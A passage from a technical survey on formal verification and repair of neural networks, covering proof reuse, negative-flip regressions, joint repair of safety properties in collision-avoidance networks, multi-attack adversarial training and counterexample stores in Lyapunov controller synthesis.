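If one layer's values no longer fit inside its old set, the verifier can enlarge that set and propagate it through later layers until the result fits inside an old set again. If it never does, the verifier must check whether the network can reach the added values. In the worst case, the first layer fails and nothing can be reused.

Another approach stores *templates*. A template is a region of values at some middle layer from which every output is known to be acceptable. If the values for a new check fall inside it, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. In *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022) present FANC, a tool that adapts one network's templates to a modified version of that network. On networks with rounded weights, the median speed-up was 1.55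 and the best was 4.1. They also tested several networks after deleting increasing shares of the weights. For one digit classifier, the speed-up stayed near 2.8 until 60% of the weights were deleted, fell to 1.09 at 70%, and disappeared at 80%. They suggest a quick measure of how much the two networks' layer outputs differ, which predicts fairly well whether reusing templates will save time.

Templates suit robustness checks, where a single image can generate hundreds of closely related questions. They suit a short list of unrelated properties much less, as a cost formula in Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, makes clear. Reuse saves time only if

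ρ(L − k)/L > λm/r + c

The left side is the work saved, where ρ is the fraction of checks that fit a template, L is the number of layers, and k is the layer where the templates are. On the right, m is the number of templates, λ is the work needed to make one (measured in full verification runs), r is the number of checks that share the templates, and c is the work needed to look for a match. Suppose 90% of checks fit a template at layer 2 of 7, which saves 64% of the work. If making one template takes as much work as five full runs and lookups take none, eight checks are needed to recover that work. A network with five different properties would have too few checks, and properties with different output sets can't share a template anyway.

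Das and colleagues studied many checks on one network, and even there templates sometimes slowed verification. A template must allow for every hidden unit that could be either on or off in any of the checks it covers. If these units vary a lot between checks, the template becomes too loose to prove anything.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a method that records which combinations of cases a verifier has found impossible and reuses that information in later checks of the same network. This could speed up the final check of all the properties, but the information is reusable only while the weights stay fixed, because retraining changes which combinations are possible.

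### Counting inputs that become wrong

Many networks have no formal properties or are too large to verify, so their developers usually count regressions on a labelled test set. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls an input a *negative flip* if the old network classified it correctly and the new one gets it wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. The negative flip rate is the fraction of test inputs that are negative flips.

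Suppose the old network is right on 900 of 1,000 images and the new one on 920. The update may have fixed 20 images and broken none, or it may have fixed 60 and broken 40. Accuracy rises by two percentage points either way. In the second case the negative flip rate is 4% (40 of all 1,000 images), but 4.4% of the 900 images that used to be right are now wrong. The 4.4% figure is better for a repair log, because only inputs that were right before can regress. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds a third figure, the share of the new network's errors that are negative flips. Here it is 40 out of 80, so half of the new network's errors are new.

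Negative flips are common even when a model improves overall. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flip rates above 60% in some language model updates, with more flips when the overall gain was small. This is partly due to the scoring, since tasks such as dialogue summarisation use a continuous score, and even slight changes in it can count as flips.

Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, tried to avoid negative flips entirely. The work comes from the technology company Fujitsu and first appeared at a conference in 2023. The network sorts car images into seven classes for possible security uses, and the dataset contains 10,186 images. The team distinguished between keeping overall accuracy from falling and keeping every correctly classified image correct. Many of Fujitsu's customers are not software experts and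 may expect the second, stricter guarantee, since conventional software can often provide it.

Their method, NeuRecoverLite, doesn't retrain the whole network. It looks for weights that strongly affect the misclassified images but not the correctly classified ones. It then searches for better values for just those weights, scoring each candidate roughly as

score = share of faulty images fixed + α · share of correct images kept + a term for the loss

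where α sets how heavily a broken image counts. A stricter option gives a score of zero to any candidate that breaks even one of the sampled correct images. The team tried 66 settings by hand and ran each ten times, on three repair tasks:

- For partly hidden cars, overall accuracy didn't fall, but the repair always broke some individual images.
- For front and back views, some settings broke no images, with a small gain in accuracy.
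- For front and back views that had been rare in the original training data, some settings again broke no images, but the gain was smaller still.

When the team allowed no broken images in either the training or the test data, the method fixed very few images, sometimes none or one. Some settings left the weights almost unchanged, which avoids regressions but repairs nothing. Raising α from 4 to 6 reduced both the number of broken images and the number of fixed ones.

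Checking more correctly classified images during the search made the results worse. The score counts broken images as a share of the sample, so with α = 6, the penalty for breaking one image is 6/500 = 0.012 in a sample of 500 but only 0.006 in a sample of 1,000. With the larger sample, the search is therefore more likely to accept a change that breaks an image. Anyone who enlarges the sample should raise α in proportion.

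These results are probably optimistic, since the team searched by hand for settings without regressions and reported the best ones. They are consistent with *NeuRecover* (2022), which introduced the fuller version of the method. That version caused fewer regressions than ordinary retraining but also fixed fewer faults.

### What flip counts miss

An update can break a property without causing any negative flips. The ACAS Xu advisory depends only on the lowest score, but property 2 concerns the highest. Suppose that at some input "weak left" has the lowest score before and after an update, while "clear of conflict" rises from the third-highest score to the highest. The network now violates property 2 at that input, but there is no flip because the advisory is the same.

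Testing on sampled inputs can also miss violations. Property 2 covers such a small region that 10,000 uniformly chosen inputs include only about two from it. Drawing all 10,000 from the property's input set helps, but if the violations occupy a millionth of that set, the sample still has a 99% chance of missing them all.

*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) also counts *robustness negative flips*, cases where the old network was robust to small changes to an input and the new one isn't, even if it still classifies the original input correctly. This is closer to checking a property because each flip concerns a whole neighbourhood of inputs.

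## Repairing several properties jointly or in turn

When two properties keep failing alternately, engineers should first check whether any network could satisfy both. If none can, further rounds of repair are useless and someone has to change the requirements.

### Whether the properties can hold together

Take a network f with one input and one output, and two properties:

- A: f(x) ≥ 1 for every x from 0 to 2
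- B: f(x) ≤ 0 for every x from 1 to 3

Both properties cover the inputs from 1 to 2, where the output would have to be at least 1 and at most 0. A constraint solver can find this conflict with two queries. The first looks for an input that belongs to both input sets:

0 ≤ x ≤ 2 and 1 ≤ x ≤ 3

The solver returns a solution such as x = 1.5. The second query looks for an output that both properties allow:

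y ≥ 1 and y ≤ 0

No network can satisfy two properties whose input sets overlap but whose output sets don't. Queries that check for this conflict take far less time than verification because they leave out the network and involve only a handful of variables.

Zavatteri and colleagues call a property *realizable* if some function satisfies it at every input. Their properties can also tie the output to the input, as in f(x) ≥ x. The solver then has to search for an input at which no output is acceptable. Running this search on the whole specification tests whether all its properties are compatible, however many there are. Testing them in pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose three properties cover the same input and require score a to exceed score b, b to exceed c, and c to exceed a. Any two can hold together, but all three can't.

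The test can also miss a conflict when tied scores both count as highest. If two properties require different advisories to have the highest score, the solver will make the two scores equal and report that the properties are compatible. To satisfy both, a network would need an exact tie throughout the overlap, which training will almost never produce. Requiring the highest score to lead by a small amount, such as 0.01, exposes the conflict.

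The test can also miss a conflict when two properties require the output to jump. Suppose A requires an output of 1 for every x up to and including 2, and B requires 0 for every x above 2. The input sets don't overlap, so the properties pass the test. But a network built from units of the form max(0, …) has a continuous output, which can't jump from 1 to 0 at x = 2. If there is a gap between the input sets, the output can change inside it, although a narrow gap requires a steep change.

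### Networks that are too small and training that fails

Now let B cover only the inputs from 2.5 to 3, and add a third property:

- C: f(x) ≥ 1 for every x from 4 to 5

These three properties are compatible, but a network with one hidden unit can't satisfy them. Its output has the form b + a·max(0, wx + c), which never both falls and rises as x increases. The properties require it to fall between 2 and 2.5 and rise again between 3 and 4. Two hidden units are enough:

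f(x) = 2·max(0, 2.5 − x) + max(0, x − 3)

This is at least 1 up to x = 2, exactly 0 from 2.5 to 3, and at least 1 from 4 onwards.

Training can still fail to find such a solution. Suppose the two-unit network starts as max(0, −x − 1) + max(0, −x − 2) + b. Both units output zero at every input from 0 to 5, so their weights have zero gradient and training can change only b. The network's output therefore stays constant over this range, and no constant output satisfies both A and B.

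In a real repair loop, all three problems look the same, because some property fails in every round. The compatibility test should come first, since it takes little compute and no network can satisfy properties that conflict. If the properties are compatible, it is worth retraining the same network from several starting weights on the properties alone, without the original task. If every property can be proved after one of these attempts, the network is large enough for the properties, and the earlier failure came from the training or from competition with the task. The network may still be too small to satisfy the properties and do the task well.

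If every attempt fails, the next step is to try a larger network. Success suggests that the first network was too small, but doesn't prove it, because larger networks are often easier to train as well. A proof would have to show that no weights would work for the first network, which is easy with one hidden unit but infeasible at realistic sizes. If the larger network fails too, the training method is the more likely cause.

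Zavatteri and colleagues conclude that a large enough network exists for every realizable property. This needs a qualification, because in the example with the jump at x = 2 some function satisfies both properties but no such network does. They also warn that the loop may run forever even when a solution exists, but argue from learning theory that it will end with high probability. That argument is doubtful because the theory they cite limits how often a trained network is wrong on random inputs, whereas a verifier rejects a network for a single violation, however rare.

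### What joint repair changes

Repairing properties in turn means working on one until the verifier proves it, then moving on to the next. Joint repair checks every property in every round and uses all the counterexamples in the same retraining step.

The benefit shows up in a small step. If A and B are both violated and retraining follows the sum of their gradients, A's satisfaction value changes by about

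η(‖∇s_A‖² + ∇s_A · ∇s_B)

The first term is A's own gain and the second is the effect of repairing B. If the two gradients are equally long, both properties improve unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. If the lengths differ, the property with the shorter gradient can get worse. Giving that property more weight in the loss helps, but the right weight can be hard to find. In the earlier two-weight example, both properties improve only if B counts between 1.5 and 1.67 times as much as A.

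Joint repair doesn't prevent regressions between rounds. A property that currently holds produces no new counterexample, so the retraining step includes nothing new to protect it. However, joint repair does ensure that the next check covers that property.

Muraro (2025), in *Deep Learning Meets Formal Methods*, points out that a single verifier query that looks for a violation of any property returns only one counterexample. Separate queries return up to one per property and can run in parallel. However, every round includes a check of the whole specification. Joint repair can also fail to finish. For example, SpecRepair, the tool of Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, ran out of time on a specification with five properties.

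### The Padova experiments

Muraro's master's thesis (University of Padova, supervised by Zavatteri and Bresolin) uses HorizontalCAS, an open-source collision-avoidance system similar to early versions of ACAS Xu. HorizontalCAS fixes the aircraft speeds, so its networks take three inputs instead of the five in ACAS Xu. It also uses eight time values instead of nine, which gives 40 networks. Unlike ACAS Xu, it selects the advisory with the highest score.

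Each network starts with 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, of ordinary training on 53,792 examples. Each repair round then takes a few seconds and corrects counterexamples as Zavatteri and colleagues do. The verifier Marabou returns one counterexample for each failing property, and for each one an optimiser finds the smallest change to the five scores that satisfies the property. The loop adds ten slight variations of the corrected scores to the training data and trains the network for one epoch.

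The correction itself leaves no margin. Suppose strong right must have the highest score, but it has 0.7 and weak right has 0.9. The smallest correction sets both to 0.8, a tie. The variations add at most a small lead. They also leave the input unchanged, so the ten samples give that input more influence in training but don't cover nearby inputs.

Six of the thesis's eight properties apply to all 40 networks. φ1 and φ6 require a strong turn away from a nearby intruder on the left or right. φ2 rules out "clear of conflict" when an intruder is approaching head-on. φ3, φ5 and φ7 require "clear of conflict" for distant intruders on the left, ahead and on the right. Muraro repaired each property separately, starting from the original networks each time, and then repaired all six jointly. The totals below sum the thesis's results for individual networks.

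| Properties repaired | Networks that needed repair | Total rounds | Average rounds per repaired network | Average accuracy loss (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| φ1 | 39 | 444 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| φ2 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| φ3 | 14 | 46 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| φ5 | 40 | 268 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| φ6 | 5 | 65 | 13.0 | 0.4 |
| φ7 | 15 | 34 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| All six jointly | 40 | 557 | 13.9 | 1.3 |

The joint repair succeeded on every network, in 13.93 rounds on average. Muraro compares this with 11.1 rounds for φ1 alone, though that average includes one network that needed no repair. The φ6 average of 13.0 rounds covers only five networks, so it isn't comparable with an average over all 40. The slowest single-property repair for each network is a fairer comparison, and it averages 12.95 rounds. Joint repair therefore took about one round more than the slowest single-property repair, which supports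 Muraro's explanation that all the properties share the same retraining steps.

The thesis gives the joint accuracy loss as 0.0129 percentage points, but its tables record accuracy as a fraction, so the loss is about 1.3 points. Some of this loss may have little to do with the properties. One network lost 1.1 points in a single round for φ3, after only ten new samples were added to more than 50,000 examples. Restarting training alone could cause a loss that large. An extra epoch without new samples would have been a useful control.

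Joint repair took 557 rounds, about a third fewer than the 857 the separate repairs took in total. This doesn't compare joint repair with repair in turn, which Muraro didn't run. Each separate repair started from the original network, so it had no earlier repair to preserve or break. Muraro also reports only the number of rounds, not which properties failed in each. The experiments show that joint repair works here in a moderate number of rounds, but they don't measure how many regressions it avoids.

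The results for individual networks are also noisy. The network for a previous advisory of "weak left" and 40 seconds took 57 rounds to repair φ1 alone, but only six to repair all six properties. On ten of the 40 networks, joint repair was faster than the slowest single repair. Either chance strongly affects the number of rounds, or samples for one property sometimes help repair another. On the "weak left" network for 30 seconds, by contrast, no single property took more than five rounds, but joint repair took 38. Its accuracy fell from 99.5% to 91.4%, the largest loss in the joint test. The properties may conflict, but one run isn't enough to tell.

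The six properties are easy to reconcile. φ3 and φ5 overlap for intruders between 44,000 and 50,000 feet away at angles from 0.7 to 1 radian, and φ5 and φ7 overlap on the other side. This violates Muraro's own condition that no two input sets overlap, but does no harm because all three properties require "clear of conflict". The joint test was also easier because it left out the two hardest properties, φ4 and φ8, which apply to only eight networks each. They partly contradict the training data, and repairing them took about 45 rounds on average.

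### Robustness to several kinds of perturbation

Studies of adversarial training give better evidence of what can be lost when properties are repaired in turn. An adversarial attack changes an image slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, and adversarial training trains the classifier on such images. Robustness to one kind of attack resembles a property, but most studies measure it by running attacks. Like falsifiers, attacks can miss counterexamples, so the true robustness may be lower than the reported figure.

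*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) compares two ways of training a network jointly against several kinds of attack, using either every attack's version of an image or only the worst one. With both methods, the error was usually 5 to 10% higher than for networks trained against a single attack. The paper also defines *mutually exclusive perturbations*, pairs for which robustness to one implies vulnerability to the other. These correspond to incompatible properties.

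Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, measured the trade-off with proofs instead of attacks. They limited changes to an image in two ways. The ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each pixel value, and the ℓ2 limit caps the overall size of the change. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a network trained for ℓ∞ alone was provably robust on 36.3% of images for ℓ∞ and 6.0% for ℓ2. A network trained for ℓ2 alone scored 0% and 56.5%, and one trained on a weighted sum of both losses scored 23.9% and 34.0%. The jointly trained network was well below the best score for each limit, but it was the only one with substantial robustness of both kinds.

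Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, tested what happens when different kinds of attack arrive one after another. They trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ2 attacks, then fine-tuned it against StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly, then ℓ∞, and finally ReColor, which alters colours. In the first four rows below, each stage used only the newest attack. The figures are the percentages of test images the network classified correctly under attack.

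| Latest training | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ2 | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 | 1.2 |
| StAdv | 45.5 | 54.5 | 6.1 | 42.0 | 5.9 |
| ℓ∞ | 70.5 | 11.2 | 41.6 | 63.5 | 7.7 |
| ReColor | 66.5 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 69.0 | 2.5 |
| All known kinds at every stage | 66.2 | 57.5 | 37.8 | 69.3 | 36.0 |

Training on StAdv lowered ℓ2 robustness by 24 points. Training on ℓ∞ then restored it completely, without ℓ2 examples, but lowered StAdv robustness by 43 points. This looks like the start of an oscillation, although each kind of attack appears only once in the sequence. By the end, average robustness over the four kinds was still 42%, but the model classified only 2.5% of images correctly under all four. The 2.5% figure is the relevant one for a specification that has to hold as a whole.

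The last row shows the final result of a second sequence, in which every stage trained on the worst known attack for each image. The network kept almost all its earlier robustness, and the whole sequence took about 27 hours, including the initial training. A network trained from scratch on the worst of all four attacks took 61 hours and classified 37.4% of images correctly under every attack, only slightly more than the sequence achieved. Adding requirements over time may therefore take less training time and sacrifice little robustness, provided that every update also includes the old requirements.

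Dai and colleagues also added a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's scores. When they trained with this penalty on only the newest attack, the first drop in ℓ2 robustness shrank from 24 points to under 8. At the end, the network withstood all four attacks on 19.2% of images, much better than 2.5% but about half of what training on all known kinds of attack achieved. The penalty comes from a theorem that bounds the gap between a network's losses under two attacks by how far those attacks can move its scores. The theorem doesn't bound forgetting, because both losses could rise together from one stage to the next.

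How long training stays with one requirement also seems to matter. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, worked with 21 kinds of attack. Fine-tuning on one kind after another, for three epochs each, slightly reduced overall robustness. But cycling through the kinds repeatedly in a fixed order did almost as well on CIFAR-10 as averaging over all of them at every step, with a weighted robust accuracy of 51.2% against 51.5%, and took a twentieth of the time. On SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers, the fixed cycle reached 53.0%, random order 55.9%, and averaging 56.3%. The advantage of random order matches the earlier results for linear models. Most of the time saved came from generating fewer attacks, so a repair loop has less to gain, since it usually has its counterexamples before retraining starts.

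Training on ℓ∞ improved robustness to ℓ2, but training on ℓ2 reduced robustness to ℓ∞. The inner product of the two gradients can't explain this asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions. The difference must come from longer steps or from the different weights at which each training phase began. The order in which a loop repairs properties may therefore matter, and measuring gradients at the start won't necessarily reveal the best order.

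Wang and colleagues derive a limit on how far a second training phase can move the weights before the average loss over two attacks may rise:

‖Δθ‖ < 2‖∇R_avg‖ cos ψ / λ

Here Δθ is the change in the weights, R_avg is the average loss, ψ is the angle between the gradient of R_avg and that of the new attack's loss, and λ is the greatest curvature of R_avg at the current weights. If the first phase ended at a minimum of its own loss, the gradient of that loss is zero, so the gradient of R_avg is half the new attack's gradient and ψ is zero. The limit is then the length of the new attack's gradient divided by λ. A long enough step can therefore raise the average loss even if the gradients don't conflict at first. The limit is only a rough guide for repair, since it holds only for small steps and applies only to the average loss. Even within the limit, the old attack's loss can rise if the new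 attack's loss falls by more.

Another option is to give each requirement some weights of its own. Wang, Wang and Qian (2025), in *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, kept a large pretrained image network fixed and added small trainable modules, with a separate selector for each attack that determines which modules to use. After training on five attacks in sequence, the system classified 68.6% of images correctly under the first attack, against 48.2% for an ordinary network. However, it was also 21 percentage points better on unaltered images, so its similar advantage under attack may come more from being a better classifier than from forgetting less.

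## Keeping every past counterexample

Joint repair still allows regressions between rounds. The simplest remedy is a counterexample store, which keeps every input that has ever failed. Each new version of the network must be correct on all of them.

### The retraining problem

Boetius and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem. Let x₁ to x_N be the counterexamples found so far. For a network with weights θ, let s(θ, xᵢ) be the satisfaction value at xᵢ of the property that failed there. Retraining should then

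minimise J(θ) subject to s(θ, xᵢ) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, N

J measures how far the network is from doing its ordinary task well. It can be the training loss or the distance from the original weights. After retraining, the verifier searches for the input with the lowest satisfaction value. If that value is negative, the input becomes x_(N+1) and the next round has one more constraint. A specification with several properties can add one constraint per property in each round.

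Let F_N be the set of weights that meet the first N constraints. Suppose retraining succeeds, so that its result θ_N lies in F_N, and the verifier then finds a counterexample x_(N+1). The next set of allowed weights is

F_(N+1) = F_N ∩ {θ : s(θ, x_(N+1)) ≥ 0}

The set F_(N+1) lies inside F_N and no longer contains θ_N. All later sets lie inside F_(N+1), so the loop can never return to θ_N. As long as each retraining step succeeds, every later network also satisfies all the old constraints, so there are no point regressions and the loop can't cycle through the same few networks.

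The new constraint also rules out weights close to θ_N. Suppose moving the weights by a distance d changes any satisfaction value by at most L·d. If the violation at x_(N+1) has size v, then every network whose weights are within v/L of θ_N also fails at x_(N+1).

Adding a margin makes this stronger. If retraining must reach s(θ, xᵢ) ≥ m for some m > 0, all later weights are more than m/L away from those of every network that the verifier has rejected. Only finitely many points in a bounded region can be that far apart, so if the weights stay bounded, the loop must end with either a proof or a failed retraining step. Without a margin, it is unknown whether the loop always ends for networks with bounded input sets. The margin argument's limit on the number of rounds is too large to be useful, because it grows exponentially with the number of weights, and an ACAS Xu network has 13,305. Boetius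 and colleagues used a margin of 0.0001 and saw no unusually long runs.

A store that holds only the latest counterexample has none of these guarantees. In the earlier two-weight network f(x) = wx + b, A requires f(2) ≥ 1 and B requires f(1) ≤ 0. Suppose J is the distance from the original weights (0, 0). A fails at (0, 0), and the nearest weights that satisfy it are (0.4, 0.2), where B fails. If the loop then discards A's counterexample and retrains on B's alone, it returns to (0, 0), and the same two steps repeat forever. If it keeps both counterexamples, retraining gives (1, −1) and the loop ends. When we alternated repairs on this network earlier, they made slow progress only because each one started from the latest weights.

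The guarantee also depends on retraining meeting the constraints. If a stored input still fails after retraining, the no-return argument doesn't apply to that round. In 100 repairs of a small collision-detection network, Boetius and colleagues had 10 to 12 failures, depending on which tool searched for counterexamples. Sometimes retraining could remove the counterexamples found by one tool but not those found by another.

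### What a store leaves unprotected

Each stored counterexample constrains the network at a single point. How much of the surrounding region this protects depends on the margin and on how fast the satisfaction value can change. Suppose each input ranges from 0 to 1, the margin at a stored point is 0.1, and changing every input by up to d changes the satisfaction value by at most 10d. Then the property is guaranteed only at points where every input is within 0.01 of its stored value. Covering the whole input set with cubes of this size takes 2,500 stored points for two inputs, 312.5 million for five, and about 2.4 × 10²⁰ for twelve. A property can hold everywhere with far fewer stored points, but proving that it does requires a verifier.

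A property that held from the start has no stored counterexamples. In the two-weight example, B holds at (0, 0), so no stored counterexample stops retraining from breaking B when it repairs A. B gets a constraint only after it fails. Even after a failure, a property with a larger input set would be protected only at the input that failed. Samples from the input sets of verified properties can partly fill this gap.

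### Training data, constraints or the latest batch

Repair loops differ in what they do with old counterexamples. Zavatteri et al. and Muraro add corrected examples to the training data. This is easy with any training program, but it stores one output where the property allows many. In the earlier example with the corrected pair (−3, 0), training with squared error penalises an output of −5 as heavily as an output of 5, although −5 satisfies the property. A better approach is to store the input with the property that failed and recompute the satisfaction value in every round.

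SpecRepair, the tool of Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, keeps every past counterexample. Each one has its own penalty weight, which starts at 1 and doubles whenever the counterexample still fails after a training run. After ten failures, the weight is 1,024. This prevents a counterexample that keeps failing from being lost in an average over thousands of easy examples.

It is less clear which counterexamples SpecRepair keeps. Its overview describes retraining on the counterexamples "obtained in the last step", while its pseudocode accepts any list of counterexamples. If the list contains only the latest batch, the loop can undo earlier repairs, as in the two-weight example, even if every retraining step succeeds. Boetius and Leue, who worked on both papers, later used SpecRepair's retraining method in experiments on the loop that keeps all counterexamples. Anyone who uses such a tool has reason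 to check which counterexamples it passes from one round to the next.

Boetius and colleagues also provide a direct comparison on 100 very simple models. Each model is a straight line that predicts the position of a number in a sorted list, and the specification limits the error to 100 positions. For a straight line, the worst input of each property is always at one end of its interval, so all the constraints can go into a single problem, and a standard solver finds the best line whenever an acceptable one exists. This method met the specification for 72% of the models, compared with 58% for SpecRepair's penalties and 30% for Ouroboros, a tool that adds counterexamples to the training data. With an allowed error of 150 positions, the figures were 97%, 94% and 77%.

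These results favour constraints over extra training data, at least for linear models. The tests limited SpecRepair to two rounds and Ouroboros to five. Both might have done better with more rounds, but the limits can't explain why Ouroboros did worse than SpecRepair.

### Counterexample stores in Lyapunov control

Control engineers use the same loop to prove that a controller is stable, which means that it brings a system back to a target state, such as a pendulum balanced upright. The proof relies on a *Lyapunov function* V, which gives each state a number, somewhat like its energy. V must be zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it must fall at every step:

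V(x_(t+1)) − V(x_t) ≤ −κ·V(x_t)

Here x_t is the state at time t, and κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If these conditions hold throughout a region that the system can't leave, every path that starts there approaches the target. In recent work, V and the controller are often both neural networks, trained together. Each condition is much like a property of a single network. For the falling condition, the satisfaction value is (1 − κ)·V(x_t) − V(x_(t+1)).

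*Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020) uses an early version of this loop, which adds each state that violates the Lyapunov conditions to the training set without a label. The loss recomputes the conditions from the current networks, so any function V that meets them is acceptable.

*Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) gives an example with three rounds. The verifier finds a state where the first network violates the Lyapunov conditions, and retraining includes that state. The second network satisfies the conditions at all the original samples and at the added state, but it violates them at a new state. After retraining with both counterexamples, the verifier finds no more, which completes the proof.

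Several loops also add points near each counterexample. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) does this to avoid overfitting to a single point. It also trains until the loss is zero before each check, a practical way to make sure retraining has succeeded. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) generates 20 noisy variants of each counterexample. The initial dataset has 30,000 pairs of states, and the loop runs for at most 100 rounds. At one counterexample per round, the variants would add at most 2,000 samples, or about 7%. Dilution is a bigger concern here than storage, because the 20 variants of a new counterexample make up less than 0.1% of the data and may barely affect an average loss.

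The choice of loss affects how much a single violation counts. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) allows the loss to be either the average or the largest violation among the stored states. If one of 1,000 stored states has a violation of 5 and the rest have none, the average is 0.005 and the largest is 5. The paper also uses separate stores for the two Lyapunov conditions, since a state that violates one may well satisfy the other.

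Dai and colleagues compared a training loop that keeps a growing store of counterexamples with one that keeps none. In the loop without a store, the verifier finds the worst violation of each condition, training takes a single gradient step to reduce these violations, and the verifier runs again. The table gives average computing times on three simulated systems. A quadrotor is a drone with four rotors, and the number of states is how many quantities describe the system.

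| System | States | With a store | Without a store |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 seconds | 224 seconds |
| Quadrotor in two dimensions | 6 | 948 seconds | 1,005 seconds |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | no result after 5 days | 65.7 hours |

The 948-second average makes the store look better than it was because it leaves out the two runs, out of ten, that hit a six-hour limit. Counting each of these as six hours raises the average to about 5,100 seconds, roughly five times as long as without a store. The last row is based on only three runs.

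Dai and colleagues suspect that the loop with a store overfits. A few stored states represent a two-dimensional space well, but a twelve-dimensional space would need a huge number. The training loss also fluctuated wildly with a store and fell steadily without one. This fits the covering estimate above, but they call the comparison inconclusive. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the store, because the loop with a store trains for many steps between checks, while the other checks after every step. The steadier progress may come from the smaller updates and not from discarding old counterexamples.

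Later work made large stores practical by searching for counterexamples with less computation. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) run a gradient-based falsifier from many random states. They add the states it finds to the store, train on the whole store for a fixed number of passes, and repeat. They run the verifier only after training. On a two-dimensional quadrotor that must estimate its state from distance measurements, verification took 8.9 hours, so running it in every round would have been impractical.

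As written in the pseudocode, the loop stores every state where a search ends, even if the conditions hold there. This helps prevent regressions, because some of these states protect behaviour that has never failed. The fixed number of passes is a weakness, since training can move on while some stored states still fail.

In this method, the states that a condition covers also change during training. V only has to fall at states where it is below a threshold ρ, because those states form the region that the final proof covers. Training can therefore deal with a counterexample by raising V at that state until the state is outside the region. If the region later grows to include the state, the violation may return, so counterexamples outside the current region are worth keeping.

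The older approach required V to decrease everywhere in a fixed box. Yang and colleagues found that, under this requirement, the search kept finding counterexamples throughout training on the quadrotors. When they required the decrease only in the region where V is below ρ, the search soon stopped finding counterexamples for the quadrotor with distance measurements. A set of stored counterexamples that keeps growing can therefore be a sign that the requirement is too strong.

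Storing past counterexamples is still common in this field. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), a gradient search and a verifier both add their counterexamples to the same training set. *PolarNet* (2026) describes some other methods that instead regularly rebuild the training set to cover the region where the controller currently works and a band around it. This protects states that never failed, but a past counterexample stays in the data only if the new samples happen to land near it.

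### Growth and duplicates

Testing a large store takes little time if the network is small. An ACAS Xu counterexample consists of five numbers and the name of a property, and evaluating it takes about 13,000 multiplications. An ordinary computer can test 10,000 of them in well under a second, while one run of the verifier can take minutes. Retraining on the store takes longer than testing it because retraining evaluates every counterexample many times and computes gradients.

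Constraints can also reduce accuracy. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues repaired a digit classifier with a test accuracy of 97.8% to make it robust around chosen images. When they repaired one image at a time, all 100 repairs succeeded and the median accuracy was 96.0%. With ten images at once, all ten repairs succeeded, but the median accuracy fell to 93.1%. With 25 images, three of four succeeded, with a median accuracy of 93.5%. These constraints came from different properties. Many counterexamples to a single property would probably reduce accuracy less, since one change to the network can often fix several of them.

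If retraining has met every constraint, the verifier can't return a stored input as a counterexample to the same property. An exact duplicate therefore means that either retraining failed to meet a constraint or the retraining program and the verifier rounded differently.

Boetius and colleagues use this fact to prove that the loop ends for linear models. A linear function over a box always has a worst input at a corner, and a box with five inputs has 32 corners. The verifier can return each corner as a counterexample only once, so the loop needs at most 33 checks per property. The worst input of a deep network can lie anywhere in the box, so its counterexamples can cluster together without repeating.

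Crowding can even keep the loop from ending. Boetius and colleagues give an example with one weight θ and output θ − x, which must be at least 0 for every x from 0 to 1. A θ close to zero is best for the task, but only θ ≥ 1 satisfies the property. A verifier that stops at the first counterexample it finds might return 1/6, then 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, approaching 1/2. Each time, retraining raises θ just enough to match the latest counterexample, so θ never reaches 1/2. A verifier that looks for the worst violation would avoid this by returning x = 1 immediately. A margin of 0.01 would also work, since each counterexample would then have to be at least 0.01 larger than the one before, which allows only about 100 rounds.

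If near-duplicate counterexamples are merged, it matters which one is kept. In this example, the newest constraint implies all the older ones, so the older ones can be discarded. But keeping 1/4 and discarding 3/10 would let retraining return to θ = 1/4, which the verifier has already rejected. For a deep network, it is usually hard to tell whether one constraint implies another, even if the two inputs are very close.

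### When old constraints can go

A semi-infinite program is an optimization problem with finitely many unknowns and infinitely many constraints. In 1976, Jerry Blankenship and James Falk analysed a general method for solving these programs. The method solves the problem with a finite list of constraints, adds the constraint that the solution violates most, and repeats. If the functions are continuous and defined on closed and bounded sets, the solutions get arbitrarily close to solutions of the full problem. This guarantee requires finding the best solution for each finite list and the worst violation in each check.

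Curtis Eaves and Willard Zangwill showed in 1971 that such methods can drop old constraints if the objective J rises by enough in every round. For example, if J is strictly convex and each constraint allows a convex set of weights, the loop can drop any constraint that the best weights satisfy with room to spare. Those weights remain the best because a local minimum of a convex problem is also the global one. The next counterexample rules them out, so the next solution must have a higher J. Since J rises in every round, the loop can't return to earlier weights.

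Individual counterexamples can still return. Let the network be f(x) = wx + b, let J be w² + b², and require f(2) ≥ 5, f(1) ≥ 4 and f(−1) ≥ 3. After each round, the loop drops any constraint that holds with strict inequality.

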